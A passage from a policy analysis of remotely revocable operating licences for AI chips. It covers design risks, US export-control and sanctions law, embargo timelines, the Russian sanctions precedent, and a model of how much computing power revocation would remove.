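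This is the most natural extension of the location checks now in use, and it is attractive as a measure against smuggling because a chip that reached China would slow down without anyone having to find it. It also gives a great deal of power to whoever runs the landmarks. Petrie and colleagues point out that this authority could arbitrarily decide which places are permitted. If the chip identifies itself when it contacts a landmark, the authority could also shut down a particular chip by not answering it.

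They suggest two safeguards. The chip could contact the landmark anonymously, so that the operator would not know which requests to ignore, or it could accept replies from landmarks run by several states. Anonymity is the weaker safeguard because the operator could ignore all anonymous requests. It also would not protect a country that has changed sides, because the operator could turn off the landmarks in and around that country, slowing down every chip there, whoever owned it.

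### From catching smugglers to cutting off owners

How easily a government could turn each feature against lawful owners depends on what it would have to change. A list of owners or places is the easiest to change because officials control it themselves. Firmware is harder because the chipmaker has to write the new version and the owner has to install it. A change to the chip itself affects only chips sold afterwards.

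| Feature already in place | Change to the list | Change to the firmware | Change to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Name the owners to cut off | Add a licence check and a way to stop or slow the chip | Needed if the chip lacks protected memory or cannot reject altered firmware |
| Stop command | Add the owner | None | None, but the owner can block the command |
| Operating licence | Refuse the owner's renewals | None | None |
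| Location-bound licence | Remove the country, or stop answering the owner's chips | None | None |
| Graded throttling without a licence | Name the owners to slow down | Make slow running the default without a licence | Possibly needed, if the chip cannot check licences |

Location verification is the furthest from revocation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates signal timing as highly effective, but stresses that such methods detect violations, which officials must then investigate and act on.

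A government that used operating licences to disable stolen or missing chips could start using them to enforce sanctions in an afternoon. Every few weeks, a company with 10,000 chips would send in their identity numbers, and the authority's computer would issue a licence for each chip unless someone had reported it stolen or an inspector had found it missing. To enforce sanctions, an official would add the company's name to the list of refusals. If a country changed its alliances, the official would add that country. The signing key, licence file, firmware and meter would stay the same, and nothing on the chip would show why its licence had not been renewed.

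Operating licences are in one respect better suited to enforcing sanctions than to stopping smuggling. A sanctioned company has already identified itself as the chips' owner, so the authority can refuse it a licence without knowing where the chips are. A front company that has secretly sent its chips to China, by contrast, can keep applying for licences in its own name and pass them on to the new holder, and the chips will run normally until an inspector finds them gone. The sanctioned company could try to move its chips to a friendly firm that is not on the sanctions list, but that firm would then have to apply for the renewals and explain how it got the chips.

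Proposals for operating licences have often included uses beyond preventing smuggling. Petrie suggested in 2024 that regulators could delay licences more widely if an advanced AI system proved very dangerous. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include the same mechanism in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a plan for pausing the largest training runs worldwide. Regulators could also refuse to renew licences to enforce sanctions.

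Chipmakers could build in some limits on this power. Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline of harmless tasks that a chip could always perform, even after its licence expired. A hospital might then lose the ability to train large models but could still run the small ones it uses to read scans. The baseline would protect buyers only if the authority could not remove it in a later firmware update. It would need especially careful wording in their design, which could require updates, perhaps every three months, and block any chip that had not installed a recent one. An authority that controlled the updates could use them much as it would use licences.

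### What could go wrong

An operating licence makes every lawful owner depend on an office that may be on another continent. If a cable breaks or the licensing server fails, chips will begin to shut down even though nobody has decided to disable them. With the staggered 90-day licences described above, 111 of the 10,000 chips would stop on the first day. This could disrupt work on many of the remaining chips too, because a large training job often has to halt when a single chip drops out.

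The usual protection against outages is to renew licences early. Suppose the owner tops up each chip to 90 days whenever it has 30 left. An outage of less than 30 days would then not stop any chips. But a sanctioned company would have the same reserve. Its first chips would stop after 30 days instead of immediately, and half would have stopped by day 60. A government could issue shorter licences to buyers it already distrusts, but any other customer it later wanted to cut off would still get the extra month.

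Power cuts are a separate problem for designs that use fresh random numbers. In Petrie's hardware version, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. To handle network failures, Petrie proposes licences that last for days and emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage devices. The long duration would not help if a storm brought down both the power and the network, because the chips would restart with no allowance and the owner would have to wait for the emergency delivery.

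Clerical mistakes would be a more common problem than storms. The authority might have to match hundreds of thousands of identity numbers to the right owners, through repairs, resales and company mergers, and a wrong entry could disable the chips of a customer who had done nothing wrong. O'Gara and colleagues list licensing on this scale among the unsolved problems. A late renewal would restore an expired chip, but the owner would lose the work it could have done in the meantime.

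#### Stockpiled licences and stolen keys

A company that feared sanctions could stockpile licences. Two unused 90-day licences for each chip would allow up to 180 days of full-speed work after the authority refused to issue more. Petrie suggests issuing new licences only after the chip has shown by attestation that it has used the old ones. The random-number designs make stockpiling harder because each licence must be issued in response to a request from the chip, and the chip loses any saved allowance when it restarts.

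A stolen signing key would be much worse, because anyone who had it could write valid licences for every chip that accepted that key. The firmware version keeps the matching public key in software, so the chipmaker could replace it in an update, but owners using forged licences would have no reason to install one. The hardware version has the public key wired into the circuit, where nobody can change it. Petrie recommends storing keys in specialised secure hardware, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to take part in each signature.

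If an attacker instead destroyed every copy of the key, nobody could renew any licence and all the chips would eventually stop for good. The authority therefore needs backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that someone could steal. Someone could also break the mathematics behind the signatures and forge them, in which case chips with the signature method built into their circuits would need replacing. Petrie proposes using several signature methods on each chip, along with some circuits that do not rely on cryptography.

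#### Tampering

Owners have physical access to the chip and can attack it directly. Petrie's firmware version would stop an owner who could only run software, but a well-equipped laboratory might defeat it. Repeating the attack on thousands of chips could be difficult. The security would also depend on the chipmaker never releasing flawed firmware, because an owner who kept that firmware could go on exploiting the flaw.

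In the hardware version, thousands of small licence-checking circuits each control part of the chip's ordinary work, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. The design is mainly meant to stop a private group working in secret, with a budget of perhaps $1 billion, from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Petrie treats a state that attacks the chips openly as a harder case.

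That harder case matters more for revocation than for smuggling. Smugglers usually want to stay hidden, so a tamper-evident seal can deter them if inspectors sometimes visit. A sanctioned company has already lost its renewals and may not care who sees the broken seal. A government that has changed sides could refuse to admit inspectors and have its best engineers spend years trying to break the lock. A lock that is good enough to discourage smuggling may therefore fail against the owners a sanctioning government most wants to stop.

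### Chips sold without the feature

These licences would affect only chips that check for them. In principle, a firmware update could add the check to some chips already in use. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chipmaker could produce a working trial version in three months and offer the update to existing owners within a year. The H100's published security features suggested that it could support such a licence. More than two years after Petrie's estimate, no chipmaker has announced such a licence.

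The larger obstacle is persuading owners to install the update. Once it is installed, the chip can permanently reject older firmware, so the owner cannot go back. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. As with location checks, a company already under sanctions would have little reason to cooperate, especially with an update that could shut down its own chips. The authority would have to get the licence check onto the chips while relations were still good. Otherwise, it could withdraw drivers and support, but the hardware would keep running.

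New chips would take longer but would not need the owner's agreement after the sale. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the security features strong enough. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the technical volume of Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' project, set a goal of deployment by 2027. That now looks too optimistic for the full design, since in April 2026 Ansari listed hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari also cites an estimate that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. On these estimates, if chipmakers began at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

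Revocation could have an effect before then because newer chips are more powerful. A company might have 5,000 old chips that need no licence and 5,000 new ones that do, with each new chip two and a half times as powerful as an old one. Refusing to renew its licences would stop half its chips but remove about 71 percent of its computing power. The old chips would keep working until they wore out or became too expensive to run, and the company would have good reason to maintain them. Governments would also struggle to verify that old chips had been retired, a task Hendrycks and colleagues count among the open-ended problems that engineering alone cannot solve.

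## How US law would reach a chip already sold

An operating licence would give a government the technical means to stop a lawfully sold chip from working, but a US official would also need a legal basis for doing so. Export rules provide only a limited basis because they mainly control where goods go and who receives them. Sanctions law is broader because it can forbid Americans to do anything that helps the chip's owner. Here, an "export licence" is the government's permission to send a chip abroad, and a "renewal" extends a chip's operating licence.

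### The events that export rules govern

BIS applies the Export Administration Regulations to particular events in the life of a product. Three of them matter most for chips.

| Event | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States | A server maker ships a rack of chips from Texas to Malaysia |
| Re-export | Sending an item from one foreign country to another | The Malaysian buyer sells the rack to a company in Thailand |
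| In-country transfer | Changing an item's user or use within one foreign country | The Malaysian buyer sells the rack to a company across the street |

The regulations also cover chips that never enter the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but under the "foreign direct product" rule the US government claims control over foreign-made goods that depend on certain American technology. For advanced chips this claim applies worldwide.

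Running a chip is not normally one of these events. A company that lawfully bought 10,000 chips and uses them in the same building for the same purpose exports and transfers nothing, even if it is later put on the Entity List. After the listing, its suppliers would need an export licence to send it more chips, spare parts or software, but it could go on using the chips it has. This is why the H20s already in China kept running after April 2025.

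The law treats a diverted chip differently, because General Prohibition Ten forbids people to use, store, finance or service an item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. A person who knowingly runs a smuggled chip can therefore commit an offence without moving it. The provision gives officials a legal reason to disable smuggled chips, but it does not apply to a lawful buyer whom the US government later turns against.

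### Conditions that last after delivery

An export licence can come with conditions that still bind the parties after the chips arrive. In January 2026, BIS began to consider exports of some advanced chips to China case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that one condition is that exporters must require recipients to screen their own customers, so that banned companies and foreign militaries cannot use the chips over the internet.

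BIS has also set conditions on where approved companies may put their chips. Under one scheme, data-centre operators from the United States and close allies could get a single approval to build in many countries. They had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under that approval. Operators from the allied countries could keep no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the United States and those allies. This limit applied regardless of when they had bought the chips, so an allied operator with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could place at most the equivalent of 25,000 elsewhere.

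A future export licence could make the sale conditional on the buyer accepting an operating licence and allowing the US government to stop its renewal if the buyer comes under sanctions. BIS could probably impose these terms without a new statute. But they would bind only buyers whose purchases needed an export licence, and until November 2026, companies in much of the world could buy advanced chips without one.

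BIS can suspend or revoke an export licence at any time, which stops shipments that have not yet gone out but does not undo a finished sale. The AI Overwatch Act, as Brian Mast introduced it in December 2025, would end existing export licences for advanced chips bound for China and other "countries of concern", and let Congress review new ones. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026. A Chinese company that had received half of an order would lose the second half but keep the first, and the cancellation would not stop those chips from working.

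### The rule of November 2026

For years, US export rules hardly covered renting out a chip's computing power. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the main export control statute to let BIS regulate remote use directly, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

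The bureau then acted without waiting for the bill to become law. An interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it, came into force on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for an export rule. The Treasury, which is in charge of financial sanctions, has therefore already shaped policy on chips abroad.

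The rule gets around the old position on cloud computing by regulating the chip's intended use. Suppliers now need an export licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS calls the embargoed countries group D:5, which includes China and Russia. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is.

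"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Perkins Coie, a law firm, equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, or about 15,800 units each, so the threshold is about 760 chips of the H100's class. Almost any AI data centre exceeds it, as *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) points out. Operators cannot easily avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

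#### Chips already installed

The rule can apply to chips that were already abroad when it took effect. Its controls cover later changes in use, even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppose a Malaysian cloud company bought 10,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks and decides in 2027 to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese firm. Those 1,000 chips represent 15.8 million units, which is over the threshold, so the company would need an export licence for the new use even though no chip would leave its rack. It could rent out 500 without a licence unless the firm and other customers from the restricted countries already used enough of its chips to push the total over the threshold.

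The rule deals separately with data centres that were already serving such customers when it appeared, because they have not changed their use. To continue, they need to get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or they will "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would withhold new chips, and the rule does not order anyone to disable the old ones. An operator could also comply by dropping the customers and renting the same chips to someone else.

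Morrison Foerster add that BIS makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. This dispute could affect installed chips more than the 90-day deadline does, because if BIS could show that a supplier had broken the rules in force at the time, General Prohibition Ten might make it unlawful to keep using or servicing the chips. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 give operators a good counterargument, at least where they sold only computing time and the chips' owner was not itself subject to restrictions.

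The rule's other main part requires an export licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferred within those countries. Buyers with a US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. A company in Singapore that already owns chips can keep using them, but it may now need a US licence to sell them to a neighbour, although this requirement did not exist when it bought them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions.

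### What sanctions add

The main sanctions statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets the president block property, ban trade and forbid services after declaring a national emergency over an unusual foreign threat. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) turns the president's orders into detailed rules and lists of names.

Blocking freezes a sanctioned party's property, but only where the United States has jurisdiction over the property or the person holding it. If a sanctioned company keeps 2,000 of its chips in Virginia and 8,000 in its own country, the landlord in Virginia must freeze the 2,000 at once, but blocking does not reach the other 8,000. The statute lists the "use" of property among the things a president may prohibit, so an order could forbid the company to run its chips, though a foreign company at home would have little reason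 to obey.

An order can still bind the American companies those chips depend on. When the US government blocks a company, it normally also forbids Americans to provide goods or services to that company or for its benefit. The ban extends to any firm at least half owned by blocked parties, counting their stakes together. Nvidia could no longer repair the blocked company's machines, advise its engineers or send it software updates, and a ban that broad would also cover renewals.

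The US government can also ban a type of service to everyone in a country without naming each customer. On 12 June 2024, OFAC barred Americans from providing anyone in Russia with IT consulting and design services, or with support and cloud services for business management software and for product design and manufacturing software. The Commerce Department separately restricted exports of the software itself. Both measures took effect that September.

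Under the Russian ban, a factory with a design program installed on its own machines could keep using it without updates or support, as long as the licence did not need renewing. A factory that used a similar program through an American cloud service would lose access when the provider complied. A chip already sold is like the installed program, but an operating licence would make it depend on its supplier after the sale, as the cloud service does.

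The 2024 ban would probably not cover renewals of a chip's operating licence, because the licence is neither business-management nor design software. But the president's order behind the ban lets the Treasury prohibit further categories of services. A new order against another country could include "services that enable the operation of advanced computing equipment".

### Whether a renewal is a new supply

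If every renewal counts as a new supply of software or services, an embargo on those supplies also bans renewals unless it exempts them. The chipmaker would stop renewing operating licences to comply, and the chips would slow down or stop as their licences ran out, without officials having to order anyone to disable them.

Export law supports this argument fairly well. In advisory opinions that Wiley Rein describes, BIS found that a foreign user of a program on a US server received no export, provided that the user did not receive any code, controlled technology or "software license key". An operating licence resembles such a key. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, from December 2024, also put keys that unlock hardware or renew the right to use it under the controls for the corresponding software. A chipmaker would therefore struggle to argue that a renewal is only an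 administrative step.

But License Exception TSU could protect ordinary owners. It lets a seller provide the minimum software needed to operate equipment that it exported lawfully. A renewal fits that description well, since a chip with an expired licence may not operate at all. However, BIS wrote the exception for software like drivers, and nobody has tested whether it covers licence renewals. If it applied, a chipmaker could keep renewing after a general tightening of export rules, unless BIS withdrew the exception. It would help a company on the Entity List much less, because most listings rule out the usual exceptions.

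The question is easier under sanctions, because it does not matter whether a renewal is software. Checking an owner's request and signing a reply is a service, and sanctions on a blocked company cover almost all services. The US government has already penalised similar conduct. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3 million to settle an OFAC case over 1,339 apparent violations involving Cuba, Iran, Syria and Russia. The conduct included activating software licences from servers in the United States and Ireland for people under sanctions. The case involved ordinary software and ended without a court judgment, but activating a software licence is nearly the same step as signing a renewal for a chip.

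Sanctions orders commonly apply "notwithstanding any contract entered into" before they took effect. Under such an order, it can be illegal for a chipmaker to provide renewals that the buyer paid for when it bought the chip, just as it can be illegal to ship goods paid for last year. The buyer might object that the chipmaker is only completing an old sale, which would matter in a contract dispute but wouldn't exempt the renewals from the order.

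The emergency powers statute also exempts "information or informational materials", a provision Congress wrote to protect books, films and similar works. A renewal is a small file of information, so a buyer could try to claim the exemption. OFAC's usual regulations would make this difficult because they do not exempt material that did not fully exist at the time of the transaction, and the authority creates and signs each renewal only when the owner asks for it.

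The argument is weakest if someone outside the United States issues the renewals. Most sanctions programmes bind companies incorporated in the US and their foreign branches, but not separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. A chipmaker could set up a licensing company in, say, Switzerland, with its own staff and keys. That company would still have to avoid involving Americans or US servers in the work, and US export rules might apply to any American software it used. OFAC could also threaten to sanction the Swiss company itself. A chipmaker whose main business is in California would be unlikely to take the risk without the government's approval.

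If a federal agency issued the renewals itself, it could lawfully renew a sanctioned owner's chips if its superiors told it to, because sanctions programmes usually exempt the government's official business from the ban that applies to private companies. In practice, the agency would need a very good reason to help a company that the president had just sanctioned.

On balance, the renewal argument is strong for a blocked company or a country under a broad ban on software and services. It is uncertain where BIS has only tightened ordinary export controls. It does not apply to chips in use today, because they need no renewals.

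### The days after an embargo

Suppose the cloud company from the earlier example has 10,000 chips on staggered 90-day licences, this time measured in calendar days, so about 111 licences come up for renewal each day. The US president then signs an order that bans the supply of software and computing services to the company's country and blocks a few named firms with ties to that country's army.

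Treasury orders of this kind often take effect as soon as officials publish the firms' names, partly so that the firms cannot move their money first. The chipmaker's lawyers would add the firms to its refusal list that day. If the cloud company were one of them, its first 111 chips would stop the next day and the last on day 90.

Most other customers would probably get a wind-down period. OFAC often issues a "general license", an exemption that lets everyone finish certain business by a fixed date. A period of 30 to 90 days would be plausible for a country whose banks or power companies used American chips, since the Russian software ban allowed three months.

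The wording of the wind-down exemption would greatly affect how long chips kept working after an embargo. Suppose the exemption lasts 30 days and lets the chipmaker issue ordinary 90-day renewals. A chip renewed on day 30 could then run until day 120. If the cloud company kept to its normal renewal schedule, half of its fleet would still be working on day 75. If the chipmaker let it renew every chip on day 30, the whole fleet would work until day 120, 90 days after the exemption ended.

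OFAC could avoid this by allowing only short renewals that expire on day 30. About a third of the chips, roughly 3,300, would need one because their existing licences would otherwise run out before then. These chips would all stop on day 30. The rest would stop at about 111 a day until day 90, as their existing licences expired. The chipmaker would have to be able to issue licences with an unusual end date, and should build this into the system well before any crisis.

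#### Hospitals and allied firms

Some owners would ask to keep using their chips. US sanctions programmes commonly exempt food, medicine and medical devices, and OFAC renewed exemptions for medical trade and internet communications on the day it announced the Russian IT ban. A hospital with its own chips could fit into this system without much trouble. OFAC would publish an exemption, the hospital would show that it qualified, and the chipmaker would mark the hospital's chips as renewable.

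A hospital that rents computing from the cloud company would be harder to protect. Its scans might run on 40 chips today and a different 40 tomorrow, while a bank or an army contractor uses the first 40. If OFAC exempted the chips, the cloud company could use them for other customers. If it exempted only the medical use, the chipmaker would need a way to check what the chips were doing. The simplest solution might be to revoke all of the cloud company's chips except a fixed number reserved for hospitals and subject to inspection.

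Foreign companies with operations in the country would want exemptions as well. The Russian ban exempted services to businesses in Russia that Americans owned or controlled. A German carmaker with a data centre there was not automatically exempt, and would have had to find another exemption or apply for its own. A firm waiting for an answer might tolerate missing updates to ordinary software, but if its chips needed operating licences, they could stop working before officials decided on its application.

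#### The chipmaker's liability

A chipmaker that issued a forbidden renewal by accident could still face a penalty, because civil liability under the sanctions statute does not require intent. In 2025 the maximum for each violation was the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction. If OFAC counted each renewal separately, one round of renewals for 10,000 chips would carry a theoretical maximum penalty of nearly $3.8 billion. Deliberate violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

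Penalties for honest mistakes tend to be far lower. Microsoft's settlement came to about $2,200 for each apparent violation, which the company had reported itself. Even so, a chipmaker would have stronger reasons to refuse a doubtful customer than to renew for one, because a mistaken renewal could bring a federal investigation, while a mistaken refusal might lead to a lawsuit and a complaint from an embassy. Banks often turn away lawful business from countries under sanctions for this reason, and chipmakers would probably do the same. More chips could therefore stop working than the order required.

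A foreign buyer could also sue the chipmaker in the buyer's own country for damages over the lost computing, and the court might not accept US sanctions as an excuse. A contract that let the chipmaker stop renewals whenever US law forbade them would help, though a hostile court could ignore that term too and seize the chipmaker's local assets.

### A country that changes sides without sanctions

A president may not want to declare an emergency over a country that has merely signed a defence pact with a rival. BIS can respond more quietly by changing the country's place on the lists it uses to apply its rules. It moved Nicaragua into group D:5 in March 2024, after the State Department had restricted arms sales there. Such changes can be quick because Congress has exempted most export control rules from the usual duty to consult the public in advance. The November 2026 rule took effect three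 days after BIS released it.

Moving a country into D:5 also affects its companies abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes how the licence requirement for advanced chips follows a company headquartered in one of these countries wherever it operates. If Malaysia joined the group, a Malaysian company's data centre in Germany would need an export licence for its next chips. Under the new rule, a data centre in Brazil would also need a licence before it started renting significant computing power to that company.

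The most ambitious attempt to rank countries was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, and it sorted the world into three tiers:

- The top tier had the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Suppliers could send chips to those partners under a broad exception from the licence requirement.
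- The middle tier had most other countries. Each could receive a quota of 790 million units, or about 50,000 high-end chips, over a set period. Smaller orders and approved data centres had separate routes, some of which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes.
- The bottom tier had Macau and the D:5 countries, to which the rule did not offer the same routes.

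If a top-tier partner joined a rival alliance, a tier system would let BIS punish it with a short amendment moving it to the middle tier. Its companies would go from nearly unrestricted access to a national quota, and a further move to the bottom tier would cut off most new chips. The chips they already had would keep working, because the tiers governed only exports, re-exports and transfers.

If chips needed operating licences, moving a country to a different tier could also affect chips already sold there. If BIS controlled renewals as software for advanced chips and withdrew the exception for operating software, every renewal for that country would need an export licence. Officials could then refuse all of them, or approve only those for hospitals and allied firms, without declaring an emergency. A broad list could bring renewals under export controls almost by accident. The five-country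 rule, for example, covers software related to advanced chips, so if chips in Singapore had needed renewals in November 2026, their owners might have had to rely on the operating-software exception to keep them running.

The Diffusion Rule did not last long enough to test any of this. After protests from industry and partner countries, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. A country could have moved from a quota to almost open access and back to a licence requirement in under two years, as Singapore and Brazil roughly did. For chips that work without renewals, each change affected only later orders, but an owner who depended on renewals would have had to check each time whether its existing machines could keep running.

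## What switching off sold chips would add to existing sanctions

A government that cannot stop a chip remotely can still make it harder to use by forbidding companies under its jurisdiction to sell the owner new chips, repair the old ones, supply software or rent out computing power. The benefit of revocation is only what it would take away beyond these restrictions. That depends greatly on whether the government wants to shrink a country's share of the world's computing power or to stop particular work done on the country's chips.

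### What a government can already withhold

| Measure | When the owner notices | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new sales | At the next order | Every chip already installed |
| Stop parts and repair | Over years, as chips fail | Chips that have not failed, and machines rebuilt from salvaged parts |
| Withhold free drivers and firmware | When a new program needs a newer version, or someone finds a security flaw | Installed versions, and copies from other countries |
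| Withhold paid software | When the current software licence runs out | The chips, often with fewer functions |
| Refuse attestation | At the next check, often within a day | The owner's own computing |
| Close rented accounts abroad | Within minutes or days | Chips the customer owns |
| Refuse operating-licence renewals | Within days or months | Chips that need no operating licence |

A cloud provider can close a customer's account quickly because it controls the machines. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. They use much of it themselves, but a US ban on renting to a country would still cut it off from most of the largest suppliers. The country's companies would have to find a Chinese provider or rent through a front company without being detected.

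A ban on parts and repair would disable chips far more slowly than switching them off. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would develop a fault each year. A data centre with 10,000 chips would have two or three faults a day, but a restart clears some of them, and technicians can fix others with parts from broken machines. Even if every fault destroyed a chip and the owner couldn't replace any, about 62 percent of the chips would still work after five years. The share could be lower if faults become more common as chips age.

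Refusing attestation would mainly hurt a cloud company whose customers require it. Those customers might leave, but the company could keep using the chips for its own work.

### What companies withdrew from Russia

Russia offers the best evidence on how these measures work, because many suppliers left after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of some of the leading Russian-designed chips, stopped deliveries almost at once. Nvidia stopped selling hardware in Russia in March, as Kholodnova recounts in *The technology company “Nvidia” has finally left Russia*. In September the US government banned exports of advanced GPUs to Russia, and Nvidia then closed its Russian business.

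Suppliers had less success in withholding free software. Intel blocked driver downloads from Russia on 25 February 2022 but restored them late that year, describing driver updates as part of its warranty obligations. During the block, users disguised their location or found copies on forums and file-sharing networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Quietly Resumes Russia Support, Unblocks Software Downloads (Updated with Microsoft Comment)* (2023). Microsoft reportedly blocked Windows updates and security patches in September 2022, but TechSpot reports that Windows 11 updates were available again by January.

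Nvidia's drivers also became unavailable in Russia and Belarus for a day in October 2024. Ukrainska Pravda's *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates for users from Russia* (2024) noted that people could still download them by disguising their location. The block was presumably a technical error, according to www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (2024), so it is weak evidence of what a deliberate ban would do. Still, the workaround suggests that a government would struggle to withhold a file that anyone abroad can download.

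Paid licences gave Nvidia more control. In July 2022 it stopped selling and renewing Russian licences for Grid, software that lets several users share one graphics card. Andreikovets reports in *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies* that a server with two cards had supported eight cloud-gaming customers at once and could now support only two. Prices for cloud gaming began to rise. Nvidia's refusal is the closest precedent for not renewing an operating licence, because the server lost three-quarters of its capacity even though the cards still worked. However, losing Grid affects only machines that several users share. A company training a large AI model usually gives each job whole chips, so it can do without Grid.

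#### The effect on Russian AI

The ban on new hardware had a much larger effect. A Wall Street Journal analysis of trade data, republished by To Vima, found that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips for AI were 84 percent lower in 2024 than before the war. The share of these imports supplied by China and Hong Kong rose from 22 percent in 2021 to 92 percent in 2024. Customs data can miss smuggled goods, so the real fall may be smaller.

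At least 300 companies sent $108 million worth of Nvidia products to Russia despite the sanctions, although most did so only once (Morales, 2026, *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*). That would buy about 4,300 H100s at the $25,000 price used in Epoch AI's sales data. The number of data-centre chips must be lower, because the total includes products such as Jetson, a small computer that investigators have found in the wreckage of Russian weapons. The trade may also be shrinking, as grey-market deliveries of GPU servers have fallen sharply, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026).

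Russia's supercomputers still run on outdated GPUs, according to a Reuters report in Хартия'97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026). It is less clear how far behind this has left Russian AI. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025) reports a gap of about six months, according to industry leaders, but a former Russian technology executive told the Wall Street Journal that the country was years behind. The best Russian model ranked only 25th on a Russian-language site where users compare models, which fits the longer estimate better.

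Sanctions are only one cause of Russia's lag in AI. Russian officials say at least 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022 and have not returned. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, also blames weak property rights and the lack of independent courts, and notes that research spending has barely changed as a share of the economy since 2010. Russia would probably have lagged even with free access to Nvidia's chips, so its experience cannot show how much of the gap a chip embargo caused.

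### How much of a country's share revocation would remove

Suppose a country owns a fraction s of the world's AI computing power when an embargo cuts it off from new chips. If the world's total grows g-fold each year and the country's stays the same, its share after t years is

share(t) = s × g^(−t)

Adding up that share over all future years gives

s × ∫ g^(−t) dt = s / ln g

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and ln is the natural logarithm. Switching off all the country's chips on the first day would remove this whole amount, and no later or partial shutdown could remove more. For g = 3, the result is about 0.91, so the country would lose the equivalent of holding its starting share for 11 months.

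The value of g depends on what the government wants to compare the country with. The table shows several of Epoch AI's measurements.

| What is growing | Growth per year (g) | Most that revocation could remove, in years of starting share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 1.09 |
| World computing capacity, latest year | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| World stock of AI computing power, during 2025 | 3 | 0.91 |
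| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6 | 0.66 |
| Computing used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5 | 0.62 |

The 2.5-fold and 2.6-fold figures come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the tripling in 2025 from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The first row measures new sales, not the total in use, though both would grow at the same rate if sales kept rising steadily for long enough. The best current value for a country's share of world computing power is probably 2.6. A government worried about a rival training the most advanced models should use a higher figure. That makes revocation less valuable, because the rival would fall behind faster even without revocation.

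If a country has 2 percent of the world's computing power and g = 2.6, an embargo alone would reduce its share to 0.77 percent after one year, 0.30 percent after two and 0.11 percent after three. About 60 percent of the computing that revocation could remove is therefore in the first year. If the government waited a year before switching the chips off, it would remove only the equivalent of about 0.4 years at the starting share.

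Chip failures would lower the maximum only slightly, from 1.05 years to about 0.95 if 9 percent of the chips fail each year and the owner cannot replace them. Retiring the whole fleet after five years would make almost no further difference, since by then the country would have only about half a percent of its starting share. Staggered 90-day licences would expire gradually, which would reduce the maximum by roughly another 0.1 years.

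Russia fits this pattern. Even at 2.6-fold growth a year, slower than the average since 2022, the world's computing power would have grown about 46-fold between late 2022 and late 2026. The chips Russia owned at the start would have fallen to about 2 percent of their original share. If the US government had been able to switch them off in 2022, Russia would have lost their use in the first year or two, when they could still have helped it compete to build the best models. By now, the embargo has achieved nearly all of what switching them off would have.

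### Work that needs a fixed amount of computing

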